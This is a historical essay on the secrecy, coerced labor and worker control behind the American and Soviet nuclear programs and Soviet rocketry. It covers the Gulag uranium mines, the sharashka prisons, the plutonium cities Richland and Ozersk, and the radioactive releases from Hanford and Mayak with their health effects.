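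Feynman told this as a funny story about himself and may have improved it, but *Searching for a response* (2019), a historical article about his work, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent such a disaster. Besides secrecy, a lack of data contributed to the danger. Hugh Paxton, in a history reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), notes that the plants' designers had no safety guidance because the necessary experiments had to wait for enriched uranium and plutonium. Even Los Alamos had too little time or material to measure the critical mass of bare metal directly, according to the *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on its wartime research. The lack of data explains why nobody at Oak Ridge had exact limits, but not why the staff had no idea that water mattered, which Feynman called elementary at Los Alamos.

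Even the Los Alamos scientists, who knew the physics and the risk they were taking, were not safe. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) discusses the world's first four accidental chain reactions, all at Los Alamos. Paxton blames wartime urgency for the practice of doing criticality experiments by hand, which continued until one killed the physicist Louis Slotin in 1946.

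### Leaks and spies

The District kept count of its security cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* takes these totals from the project's own history:

- more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people without authorization
- more than 1,000 general investigations of suspected subversion
- about 200 cases of suspected sabotage
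- about 100 cases of suspected espionage

That is only about three leaks for every thousand of the roughly 485,000 people who worked on the bomb. Most seem to have been careless talk, and some did not involve the project's staff at all. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the terrible energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Agents never definitely traced an act of sabotage to the enemy. When somebody drove nails through the power cables of an Oak Ridge plant, the most likely culprits were disgruntled employees.

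But these figures count what agents investigated, and the agents missed the worst cases. They uncovered Soviet espionage at the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and the suspects lost their jobs. At Los Alamos, where the designs were, they read mail and listened to phone calls but "caught not one spy", according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015). There were at least three: Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team; Ted Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist; and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, agents learned of this espionage in late summer 1945. Wellerstein's claim that the spies went unnoticed for about five years fits better with Fuchs's arrest in 1950. Officials had designed the security system with Germany in mind, but Germany apparently never got a spy into the project.

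Groves's defenders can reasonably point out that the most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, where compartmentalization was loosest. That supports compartmentalization only up to a point, because even under stricter rules Fuchs would have needed much of the information he leaked for his work on the theory of the bomb. Physical security also had weaknesses. Feynman found that workmen had cut a hole in the Los Alamos fence as a shortcut, and that he could tip over a locked cabinet and pull secret papers out through the bottom.

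The project's own historians thought people protected information "largely" out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers overseas, more than because of guards or penalties. Officials had little else to appeal to, since they could not tell most workers what they were protecting. The claim is still believable, because so many people kept quiet even though someone who broke the rules usually got just a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. It also explains why secrecy failed at Los Alamos, where Fuchs spied out of communist conviction. Hall apparently did too, though Wellerstein suspects that a teenager's ego had a lot to do with it. In his confession, Fuchs described keeping his friendships and his spying in "two separate compartments" of his mind.

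### How the wartime rule became law

Much of the wartime secrecy depended on voluntary cooperation or conditions of employment, and these arrangements would not have lasted long in peacetime. Workers signed a secrecy pledge when they were hired. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements. The request was voluntary, but they mostly complied.

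The secrecy had already begun to loosen. On August 12, 1945, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project and its basic physics. That November, a committee of leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, drew up rules for releasing more information. Wellerstein calls these rules the foundation of all later policy on declassifying nuclear documents, because the committee recognized that some secrets were more dangerous than others. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves was meanwhile telling a Senate committee that the country should keep making bombs "under complete governmental control" until there was a workable international policy.

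In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but made secrecy stricter in law than it had been during the war. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with the production of bomb material and its use for power. Ordinarily, a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. Lawyers later called this "born secret". Read literally, the rule covers an idea that a physicist has at home, even if he has never worked for the government. The penalties included death for disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States. The Act also ended the sharing of atomic information with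 Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb.

Access now required an FBI investigation of a person's character, associations and loyalty, and a finding by the Commission that granting it would not endanger the country. Groves had applied a different test to Oppenheimer. Army investigators reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, but Groves ordered his clearance "irrespective of the information" because he was essential to the project. Weeks later, Oppenheimer told a security officer that a friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet agents. He named the friend as Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley, only after Groves ordered him to. Chevalier lost his teaching job, while Oppenheimer kept his post.

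In December 1953, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. He was by then a consultant and had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case for almost four weeks in the spring of 1954. It reexamined the Chevalier affair and Oppenheimer's prewar friendships, nearly all of which Groves had known about. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secret matters. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Commission agreed by four to one, a day before his contract was due to expire. Groves testified that he had been right to clear Oppenheimer in 1943 but would not do so now, as he read the new Act. In 2022, the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

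### The scientists as a priesthood

Mumford's comparison partly fits the bomb project. A small group understood the whole design, most of the workforce did not know what it was making, and secrecy protected the project from its own government. Wellerstein argues that the project's leaders had more to fear from Congress, which could have cut off the money, than from Germany, which probably could not have stopped the bomb even if it had found out about it. The scientists also had some power. Feynman, in his twenties, got a colonel to change the rules by refusing, on behalf of Los Alamos, to accept responsibility.

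But Mumford's priests wanted secrecy because it made them look infallible, while many of the project's scientists wanted less of it. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that only openness could prevent an arms race. Edward Teller, who would later champion the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that lifting the secrecy was the one cause he felt entitled to work for. The experts also did not hide their mistakes from each other. Bohr sought out Feynman at Los Alamos because Feynman was the only person there who would tell him when an idea was bad. The Army made the mistake that secrecy hid at Oak Ridge, and it took two physicists from outside to find it.

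The priesthood also did not choose its own members. In February 1942, the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed some petitions, and Bush had to overrule it. Bush explained that if the bomb began to look practical, it might be wise to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject and put them under control. He saw clearance as a way to keep hold of people as well as to trust them. In 1943, the government could not build the bomb without physicists, which gave them collective leverage that no official could ignore. By 1954, it had trained enough physicists to do without Oppenheimer, the most famous of them, and when it shut him out, it also took the classified papers from his office.

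## Forced labor and imprisoned scientists in the Soviet bomb and rocket programs

During the war, Lavrenti Beria headed the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, which also ran the Gulag, the country's system of labor camps. He could send a steamfitter to a mine in Central Asia and keep him there, while Groves could not stop one from quitting. Mumford saw Stalin's rule as a revival of the ancient megamachine, so if his model closely fits any modern program, it should fit the Soviet one. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, mentions a Gulag historian who similarly began a paper by comparing the camp system to the Egyptian pyramids.

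### Why the secret police took over the uranium mines

The Soviet government ordered its first uranium mine in November 1942, at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the atomic work, had 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. He wanted 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for one that would make plutonium.

Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, describes why so little uranium arrived over the next two years. Even rich ore was only about a tenth of one percent uranium, and newly found deposits lay 100 to 450 kilometers from the processing plant. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, at most 100 kilograms at a time. The plant needed about 2,000 tonnes of ore to make one tonne of concentrate, which was 40 percent uranium. Kurchatov's order therefore came to:

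200 tonnes of metal ÷ 0.40 = 500 tonnes of concentrate

500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 tonnes of ore

At 100 kilograms each, that would be ten million donkey loads, even if refining the concentrate wasted nothing.

In July 1943, the government tried to staff the Taboshar mine with 18 physicists and chemists, plus 450 students during their holidays. People would not go voluntarily, and the mines had no housing for them. At the end of 1944, the entire Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people. On December 8 of that year, Stalin transferred it from the ministry for non-ferrous metals to the NKVD, which could force people to work. Within three months, the NKVD had decided to send Crimean Tatars, whom it had already deported, and prisoners with useful trades to work in the industry. By August 1945, 2,295 prisoners were working for the new mining organization, Combine No. 6. Officials had picked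 them from camps around the country for their experience in mining, chemistry and engineering.

Production rose from 7 tonnes of concentrate in 1945 to 66 tonnes in 1947. By 1950, Combine No. 6 had 18,000 workers, of whom 7,210, or 40 percent, were prisoners. Many of the others were not free to leave either, including several thousand deported Tatars and Moldavians. The Moldavians had gained the right to go home in 1948, but the authorities illegally kept them because of what the deportees knew about the mines. David-Fox reports that the historian Oleg Khlevniuk counts tens of millions of Soviet citizens as "half-free", a term that seems roughly right for these people.

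After Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of the whole bomb program. The secret police already had guards, builders and a large supply of labor, which Soviet leaders tended to assume cost little or nothing. Officials well beyond the police shared this assumption. In September 1949, the president of the Academy of Sciences asked Beria for prisoners to build a garage and some staff housing. The police construction directorate was short of men by then and suggested that the Academy do its own building.

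Stalin personally signed the program's final decisions, even some that look trivial, and his signature obliged other ministries to help. The Soviet program therefore had the kind of command that Mumford described, under an identifiable ruler. This does not establish whether the orders worked as intended at the building sites.

### How many prisoners built the plants

The uranium went to Chelyabinsk-40, a plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals with its own closed city, which was fenced and left off public maps. Estimates of how many people built it differ by a factor of four or more, partly because they count different things. *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex*, by Cochran and Norris, gives a reported total of 70,000 inmates. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, an earlier Moscow Times article by Medvedev, quotes a CIA document with a higher figure.

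| Number | Who is counted | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | first prisoners transferred to the site | July 1946 | Medvedev |
| 20,376 | prisoners in the camp | end of 1947 | Medvedev |
| 45,000 | prisoners, soldiers and other builders | 1948 | Medvedev |
| 70,000 | inmates from 12 camps | not given | Cochran and Norris |
| 85,000 | 60,000 convicts and 25,000 captured soldiers | 1956, or the whole period | The Moscow Times |

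The count of 20,376 is the most reliable, since it has a date and comes from a reference work on the camps that the Russian society Memorial helped to edit. The figure of 70,000 may include everyone who passed through over several years, and perhaps soldiers as well. The 25,000 soldiers in the CIA document were more likely construction troops than men who had fought for Germany under General Andrei Vlasov, as the document described them. The Germans had captured many of these construction troops or put them to work during the war.

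These troops lived much as the prisoners did. One of them, Anatoly Osipov, recalled that officers sorted the men by who had liberated them. Men freed by the Americans got the worst food, clothing and barracks, followed by those freed by the British and then by the Soviet army. Men who had never lived under German occupation got the best.

The same newspaper article claims that "millions of prisoners" worked on the Soviet bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the later figures. In Medvedev's account, the largest prisoner counts at Combine No. 6 and four of the main atomic cities, which come from different years, add up to about 83,000. To reach even one million, those camps would have had to replace all their inmates a dozen times. Other sites would add many more, including mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia where nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were digging uranium in 1948, but probably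 not enough to support the claim.

People who worked on the bomb could hardly have missed the prisoners, however many there were. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, said in 1989 that they had put up the building for the first experimental reactor, in Moscow. The institute's social club had been their prison, with machine-gun towers at the corners of its wall.

### Whether coercion produced a disciplined workforce

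The historian Kate Brown found in the archives that Chelyabinsk-40 was much less orderly than Mumford's model suggests. About half of the first prisoners were unfit for the work. The camp was short of guards, and gangs ran work sites. The police generals were appalled that many of the laborers belonged to nationalities that the state regarded as enemies, and Beria ordered their removal. But the construction managers were racing to meet a deadline and kept these laborers because they could not spare anyone healthy. Officials eventually divided the area instead. The plutonium workers, nearly all of them Russian, lived in a well-supplied inner zone, while prisoners, soldiers, former convicts and farmers lived in outer zones.

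Mumford expected only corrupt officials to alter their orders, but these managers were not corrupt, at least in this case. Beria had ordered them to finish quickly and to get rid of the suspect workers, and they could not do both. Even in a police state, a shortage of healthy workers limited what the man at the top could demand, though it gave the workers no say.

Medvedev argues that the Soviet Union could build its atomic industry so fast mainly because of the Gulag. Prisoners built much of it, but free workers built the first Hanford reactor in about a year, even though thousands of them quit every month. The first reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 took 18 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Soviet builders, whose country had just lost some 27 million people in the war. Most of the uranium in the Chelyabinsk reactor also came from captured German stocks and from German and Czechoslovak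 mines, so the many prisoners in Central Asia contributed less to the first bomb than one might expect. The Soviet leaders probably did need forced labor to build so much so quickly in places where nobody wanted to live, but that doesn't mean forced labor was efficient.

Forced labor also let managers assign people to jobs that might kill them. Osipov recalled that only prisoners serving 10 to 15 years built the plutonium plant's chimney, which was 151 meters high and swayed by two or three meters. He said men fell to their deaths every day, though he was speaking forty years later and may have exaggerated.

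The worst job came in January 1949, after water leaked through corroded aluminum tubes and wet the reactor's graphite. The safe way to unload the reactor was to drop the uranium blocks into a pool of water beneath it, but that could damage them, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials decided to have people remove the blocks from above and sort them by hand, so that the sound ones could go back in. The work took 39 days and involved about 39,000 blocks, all intensely radioactive.

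The reactor's chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, wrote that all the men on the staff took part, along with thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov sorted blocks himself, so the danger did not fall only on people the leaders considered expendable. But the plant gave prisoners no dosimeters to measure their exposure. According to official data, 2,089 workers developed radiation sickness while the plant was being established. There is no such count for the prisoners because the plant did not record what happened to them, and in this respect they came closer to Mumford's replaceable parts than anyone at Hanford did.

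### What happened to prisoners who finished their sentences

Arzamas-16, the closed city where physicists designed the Soviet bombs, also began as a camp. Prisoners arrived in May 1946, and there were more than 10,000 by the end of 1947. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked there on the hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote about a failed uprising in which some 50 former soldiers broke out. In his account, as reported by The Moscow Times, three divisions of troops surrounded and killed them. Three divisions seems like a lot for 50 men, so the story may be exaggerated.

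After the uprising, the authorities replaced prisoners serving long sentences, who had nothing to lose, with others serving shorter ones. This made another revolt less likely, but the new prisoners would soon be free and knew where the laboratory was.

In August 1948, the camp released 2,292 people. Officials expected most of them to stay on as civilian workers and would not let them leave the area. The released prisoners worked badly, and many said openly that they had served their time and did not want to be in prison again. On December 7, the police ministry ordered the transfer of 2,000 freed Arzamas prisoners, presumably most of the same group, to a special camp near Magadan, in the far northeast. According to Medvedev, the form of the order's number means that Stalin had approved it.

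The practice soon spread to other atomic sites and to people whom no court had convicted. A woman who had worked at Chelyabinsk-40 and married a construction soldier there described being shipped to the same region in August 1949 with her husband and their three-month-old son. They lived in communal mud huts at a mine called "Longed-for One". That year, 5,665 people arrived before ice closed the sea route. By January 1952, 10,348 were living in the region under guard, on three-year contracts they could not refuse. Western intelligence learned that atomic workers were arriving around Magadan and concluded that the Soviets planned to build a nuclear power station there.

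The Soviet state began releasing the exiles in 1954, after Stalin died and his successors arrested Beria. Those released still could not live in border regions and had to promise never to talk about their work. The state limited what workers could learn, as Groves had, but it also confined people for what they already knew, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the closed cities took over the Gulag's physical isolation and its deliberately misleading language. The police gave the harshest camps pleasant names such as "Oak-Grove Camp". At Chelyabinsk-40, they called the building site "Construction 859", and the plant was known as "Combine No. 817".

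### The sharashka

The Soviet state also made arrested scientists and engineers do research and design in prisons called sharashkas. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains these prisons as a way to use experts trained before the revolution, whom the Bolsheviks needed but did not trust. The state accused these experts of sabotage, imprisoned them and had them design weapons.

The secret police sometimes seem to have arrested experts because they needed their skills. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in research that David-Fox summarizes, found that the police targeted professions useful to the Gulag and "recruited" geologists, for instance, by arresting them. The arrests at the rocket institute in Moscow are much harder to explain this way, because the police shot its two leading men. *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space program, describes how this happened.

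In May 1937, the NKVD arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the institute's patron in the army. That November, it arrested the director, Ivan Kleymenov, and his deputy, Georgy Langemak. Kleymenov refused to confess under torture. Langemak confessed, hoping to save his life, and named the rocket engine designer Valentin Glushko as another conspirator. The NKVD shot Kleymenov and Langemak in January 1938. Sergei Korolev had held Langemak's post until Kleymenov demoted him in a dispute over what kinds of rocket to build, and the demotion probably saved Korolev's life.

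The police arrested Korolev later in 1938. According to HistoryNet, his interrogators broke his jaw, and a court sentenced him to ten years. He mined gold for 12 hours a day in Siberia, where he lost all his teeth to scurvy.

In 1939, the NKVD organized its prison design bureaus, or sharashkas, into a network and began to bring specialists back from the camps. Korolev returned to Moscow for a second trial, which cut his sentence to eight years. In September 1940, he joined a bureau under Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, who had once taught him and was now also a prisoner. They worked on the Tu-2, a successful bomber that the Soviet air force used in the war. Korolev then moved to another sharashka in Kazan, where he became Glushko's deputy, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Sergei Korolev*. The prisoners there developed rocket engines and fitted them to Pe-2 bombers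 for extra thrust.

The immediate reward for imprisoned scientists was getting out of the mines. A prisoner whose design succeeded could also hope for release, though some died before it came. The authorities freed Korolev on July 27, 1944, and a little over a year later he was in Germany studying captured missiles. This was a smaller reward than Mumford's "magnificent bribe", since the state offered prisoners only the chance to win back part of what it had taken from them.

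Korolev and Glushko became very hard to replace. In February 1956, a missile designed by Korolev's bureau carried a live nuclear warhead to its target and exploded it, the first such test anywhere. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) reports that both men received the country's highest civilian honor that April, and that Nikita Khrushchev gave them country houses after the first satellite, Sputnik. It also describes how Korolev could now telephone Khrushchev without going through the ministries. Twelve years after his release, Korolev had more influence than many of the officials supposed to supervise him.

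### Whether prison helped or delayed Soviet rocketry

Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner, which supports the aviation writer Glines's claim that even Stalin's Gulag could not stifle his genius. The prison bureaus produced usable weapons in wartime, and the one in Kazan kept Korolev and Glushko working together on rocket engines. These achievements show only that the bureaus made better use of engineers than a gold mine did, not that Tupolev or Korolev would have done worse if free, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would have.

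Linda Hall Library suggests that the Soviet Union might have gained a considerable lead in rockets if Stalin had not attacked the institute. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, provides some direct evidence of delay, reporting that Korolev's rocket plane was ready for flight tests in 1938, the year of his arrest, and that the program was canceled. A modified version did not fly until 1940. Korolev lost about two years in prison and the camps, then spent nearly four working on bombers and their auxiliary engines. His German counterpart, Wernher von Braun, spent two weeks in jail during a feud between Nazi factions, according to AstronauticsNow's *German and Soviet Rocketeers*.

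The arrests probably did not cause most of the Soviet lag, though. The Germans conceived the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, in 1936, a year before the police reached the institute. No Soviet rocket of the time came close. The institute's leaders had already dropped some of the liquid-fuel work that Korolev cared about, and army chiefs were skeptical of rockets in general. Soviet income per person was also only about two-fifths of Germany's. Harrison adds that Soviet designers led the world in the one kind of rocket that mattered on the battlefield, the small artillery rocket known as the Katyusha. The police had shot its designer, Langemak, before the army fired it in huge numbers.

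Soviet engineers caught up after the prisoners' release. By 1948 they had built an improved version of the V-2, and a year later a longer-range missile. They had captured German hardware and several hundred deported German specialists to help them, and Korolev was no longer a prisoner. The purge therefore seems to have been a real but secondary cause of delay, and the sharashka seems to have partly repaired the damage that the same police force had done.

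### The prisoners who built the V-2

Germany built the V-2 rocket with concentration camp labor. After British bombers hit the research center at Peenemünde in August 1943, the SS moved production into tunnels in the Harz mountains and supplied prisoners to dig and work in them. The prisoners lived in the tunnels at first and later in a camp outside, Mittelbau-Dora. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its satellites, and about a third of them died. War on the Rocks puts the civilians killed by V-2s at nearly 2,000. Estimates that include every country the rockets struck are about 5,000, so far more people died in the camps than in the attacks.

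The SS treated most of these prisoners as expendable, and unlike prisoners in a sharashka, they usually had no way to earn their release. The engineers who had used their labor did much better. After the war, the United States brought over von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues, and the American rocket program depended heavily on what they had learned in Germany. One of them, Arthur Rudolph, had directed V-2 production in the tunnels. In the 1960s, he managed NASA's program to build the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon.

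## Richland and Ozersk, the plutonium cities

The American and Soviet governments did not want the prisoners and migrant laborers who could build a plutonium plant to run it. Chemists extract plutonium by dissolving a reactor's used fuel, and much of what remains is intensely radioactive waste. Hanford's operators did this by remote control from behind concrete walls and thick lead glass. A drunk or angry worker there could have caused a disaster, and anyone who quit left with some knowledge of a secret process.

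In an interview with the Carnegie Council, the historian Kate Brown said officials had seen single men drink, brawl and sometimes kill on the building sites. The officials wanted obedient workers and thought married couples with children were the safest choice. Each government therefore built a city for such families. The American city was Richland, near Hanford, and the Soviet one was the inner zone of Chelyabinsk-40, today's Ozersk, whose plant is now called Mayak.

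### Life inside the cities

The federal government owned Richland, including the furniture in the new houses. From 1946, General Electric ran the plant and the town under contract. According to Time, the police, the firemen and the city librarian worked for the company, which also decided where shops could open and what rent they paid. A three-bedroom house rented for $65 a month, and there were no local taxes, slums or unemployment. One resident, quoted by HistoryLink, said that if his lawnmower broke he would call General Electric for a new one.

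Archives West dates "some measure of self-governance" in Richland to 1948, so Brown's claim that the town had no elections is a little too strong. But the company and the Atomic Energy Commission kept control of most things a town council would normally decide. Plant workers also signed security oaths and agreed to surveillance of their personal and medical lives, according to *Plutonium's Fatal Attraction* (Brown, 2022).

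Residents of Ozersk needed permission to leave. Military officers governed the city instead of the Communist Party committee that ran an ordinary Soviet town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) describes poor housing and heavy drinking in the early years, with little improvement until Stalin died in 1953. Later the shops received the same supplies as the leadership in Moscow, some schoolteachers had doctorates, and workers earned about 30 percent more than others nearby. Cars and appliances were also much more common in the city, at one stage between double and twenty times the Soviet average per person.

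Both governments chose residents partly by ethnicity. According to Brown, Richland had no Black residents until 1951. The Soviet authorities treated the local Bashkirs and Tatars as security risks and did not hire them.

### Consumer rights for civil and biological ones

Brown coined the title of *Plutopia*, her 2013 history of the two cities, from "plutonium" and "utopia". She argues that residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". She uses "biological rights" to mean the right to live in a place and consume its products without taking in poisons. She writes that in the 1940s and 1950s the contractors spent more federal money on Richland's schools than on storing its most dangerous waste.

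This is very close to Mumford's magnificent bribe. Residents received real goods and gave up some freedoms, and Brown's interviews suggest that the goods were part of the reason they gave them up. The Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a report of a talk Brown gave in 2013, describes a Richland man who remembered his father knowing that he could not provide for his family so well anywhere else.

But Mumford's idea of the bribe fits the two cities less well in some respects. He thought that people who accepted the bribe could no longer choose another way of life, but Richlanders could. Some moved a few miles to Pasco or Kennewick because they wanted to own their homes, and kept working for General Electric, or at least had no trouble leaving its town. *Plutopia forever* (Kojevnikov 2014), a review of Brown's book by a historian of Soviet science, argues that Ozersk first relied on a sense of duty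 and self-sacrifice carried over from the war, and turned to consumer goods only around 1960. By then the workers' most dangerous years were over, so it is hard to argue that consumer goods had secured their obedience during those years.

Brown's own interviews also point to a reward other than goods, the confidence and pride of blue-collar workers whom the state treated like their professional bosses. In History News Network's *Comparative History* (2015), she says this proved more addictive than housing and shops. Mumford, who wrote about food, transport and entertainment, mostly overlooked it.

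The biggest difficulty with the idea of a bargain is that residents could see the civil rights they were giving up but not the biological ones. Everyone in Richland knew that the government owned the houses, but hardly anyone knew what came out of the stacks. DuPont's managers had learned during the war that "the most extreme health hazard is the product itself", and one of them estimated that five millionths of a gram of plutonium would kill. A Manhattan Project medical officer wrote "Wrong!" in the margin. Residents did not hear the experts arguing about the danger, so they could not knowingly trade away their biological rights.

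### Two tiers of workers

The plants monitored their permanent workers and took them off the most contaminated jobs if their badges showed too high a dose. They also used temporary workers for these jobs. At Mayak, soldiers and prisoners dug trenches in radioactive ground and repaired hot pipes. At Hanford, much of this work went to soldiers and migrants, many of the migrants Black or Latino. The temporary workers arrived by the tens of thousands, and in Brown's account neither plant monitored them. The plants' records did not include any illnesses these workers developed after leaving.

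*La fabrique de l’arme nucléaire dans la guerre froide* (Coumel, 2026), a review of Brown's book, cites her count of about twenty deaths and thousands of people contaminated to some degree among Mayak's civilian staff. Brown estimates that the doctors missed 90 percent of the people who worked on the site. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in 1958 that one worker out of 18,000 had died at Hanford since 1944. Such figures depend on who counts as a worker. Hamblin (2014), in *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, makes this point about the Soviet plant, which could claim a strong safety record partly because soldiers and prisoners had cleaned up its worst accident. He compares this to the American practice of leaving Navajo uranium mines out of the official nuclear fuel cycle.

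However, monitoring did not keep workers safe. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) reports that workers in Mayak's main plants received an average of about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, roughly ten times today's international limit for workers. (A milligray is a thousandth of a gray, which measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body.) The permanent staff had better records and housing than the prisoners in those years, but their doses were still high.

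### What the plants released

Accidents account for only part of the contamination. Both plants put waste into rivers, trenches and the air as a matter of routine.

The most important release from Hanford's stacks was iodine-131, which falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to let the used fuel stand. The recommended wait was 90 days:

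90 days ÷ 8 days = about 11 halvings, which leaves 1/2,400 of the iodine

16 days ÷ 8 days = 2 halvings, which leaves 1/4

During the war, Hanford shortened the fuel's cooling period to save time. In December 1949, it deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, in an experiment called the Green Run, to see how the radioactivity spread across eastern Washington. By the usual estimate, roughly 8,000 curies of iodine escaped. (A curie is the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) Hanford released 27 petabecquerels (about 730,000 curies) of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, a study of a British reactor accident. The Green Run is notorious because it was intentional, but it made up only around one percent of that total.

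In 1948 Herbert Parker, Hanford's chief health physicist, shut down processing because of the iodine and because corroded ducts were releasing radioactive flakes, which monitors tracked as far as Spokane, a hundred miles away. Two days later, a team from the Atomic Energy Commission arrived, reprimanded him and ordered the plant back to full speed.

Hanford also discharged up to 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia River, mostly in water that had cooled the reactors. Mayak's discharges to the Techa River were smaller in curies but much worse for the people downstream. When the plant's waste tanks filled up in 1949, the managers chose to pour high-level waste into the river rather than stop production. Brown gives a rate of 4,300 curies a day until 1951 and a total of 3.2 million, which agrees with about two years of dumping. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and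 their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, put the total for 1949 to 1959 at about 2.7 million. The Columbia is a huge, fast river, and much of what Hanford put in it decayed within hours or days. The Techa is slow and marshy, and at one time a fifth of its flow was plant effluent. It carried strontium and cesium, which stay radioactive for decades, and villagers drank from it because nobody had told them it was contaminated. Doctors first examined the riverside settlements in 1951. Over the next ten years, soldiers moved some of the villages and left others where they were.

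On September 29, 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded. Brown says that 20 million curies fell on the surrounding countryside, while Shishkina and colleagues put the atmospheric release at 2 million. The larger figure is probably the tank's total contents, most of which fell nearby. Soldiers first evacuated seven of the 87 contaminated villages, then another 23 in 1960. Between 7,500 and 25,000 people worked on the cleanup, and the fate of 92 percent of them is unknown.

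Brown's book calls this a megaton nuclear explosion, which Hamblin rightly questions. A megaton is dozens of times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and NTI's *Mayak Production Association*, a profile of the plant, describes the blast as chemical. Brown's totals for the radioactivity released also need care. She told one interviewer that each plant released 350 million curies, while a summary of the book says at least 200 million, compared with 50 to 100 million for Chernobyl. These totals presumably include waste that went into the ground or into Lake Karachai, Mayak's dump after the Techa. Waste in a lake is a serious danger, but it does not reach people the way smoke does. Chernobyl released nearly seventy times as much iodine-131 as Hanford.

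### What the health studies found

The Techa villages are one of the few places where researchers could follow a whole population, of all ages, after years of exposure at low rates. They estimated each person's dose from where he or she had lived, then compared death rates at different doses. The result is an excess relative risk:

excess relative risk = (death rate at a given dose ÷ death rate with no dose) − 1

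*Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort* covers deaths from 1950 to 2007 and finds an excess relative risk of 0.61 per gray. This means that a person who received one gray was about 61 percent more likely to die of a solid cancer (any cancer other than those of the blood) in a given year than a similar person who received none. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 1.27. The researchers attribute about 50 of the 2,303 solid cancer deaths, or 2 percent, to radiation.

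Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, combines these villagers with people exposed to the 1957 explosion, 47,950 in all. The risk comes out almost the same, at 0.06 per 100 milligrays, and the interval is narrower, from 0.018 to 0.107. The average dose was 37 milligrays, which gives a rough idea of the overall toll:

0.06 × (37 ÷ 100) = 0.022, or about 2 percent more solid cancer deaths

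That would be around 80 of the 3,783 solid cancer deaths, with an interval of about 25 to 145. Doses were much higher for the 1,598 people exposed to both the river and the explosion, who received 271 milligrays on average, enough to raise their risk by about 16 percent.

Studies of new cancer cases had similar results. Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015), in *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, followed 17,435 people. They found a clear effect of radiation on only two individual cancers, those of the esophagus and the uterus, but think it probably raised the risk of most others. The proportional increase in leukemia was much larger. One analysis in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* links 40 percent of 50 leukemia deaths to the exposure.

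These are real deaths, though far fewer than one would guess from Brown's account, in which 97 percent of people in the riverside communities have a chronic illness. That figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for similar villages on a clean river. But cancer deaths aren't the only possible harm, and a third of the combined cohort moved away or could not be traced. Soviet doctors diagnosed about a thousand patients with chronic radiation sickness, a condition American doctors have been reluctant to accept.

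The main American study looked at thyroid disease in 3,440 people who had been children near Hanford between 1944 and 1957. Researchers reconstructed their doses from the iodine, which came mainly through milk. *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, a 2020 review, gives the average dose as 174 milligrays and the highest as 2,823. People with higher doses were no more likely to have an underactive thyroid or autoimmune thyroid disease. There was also little evidence of a link with thyroid cancer, but the study found only 19 cases. The results make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a modest one, especially since nobody can measure how much milk a child drank in 1945.

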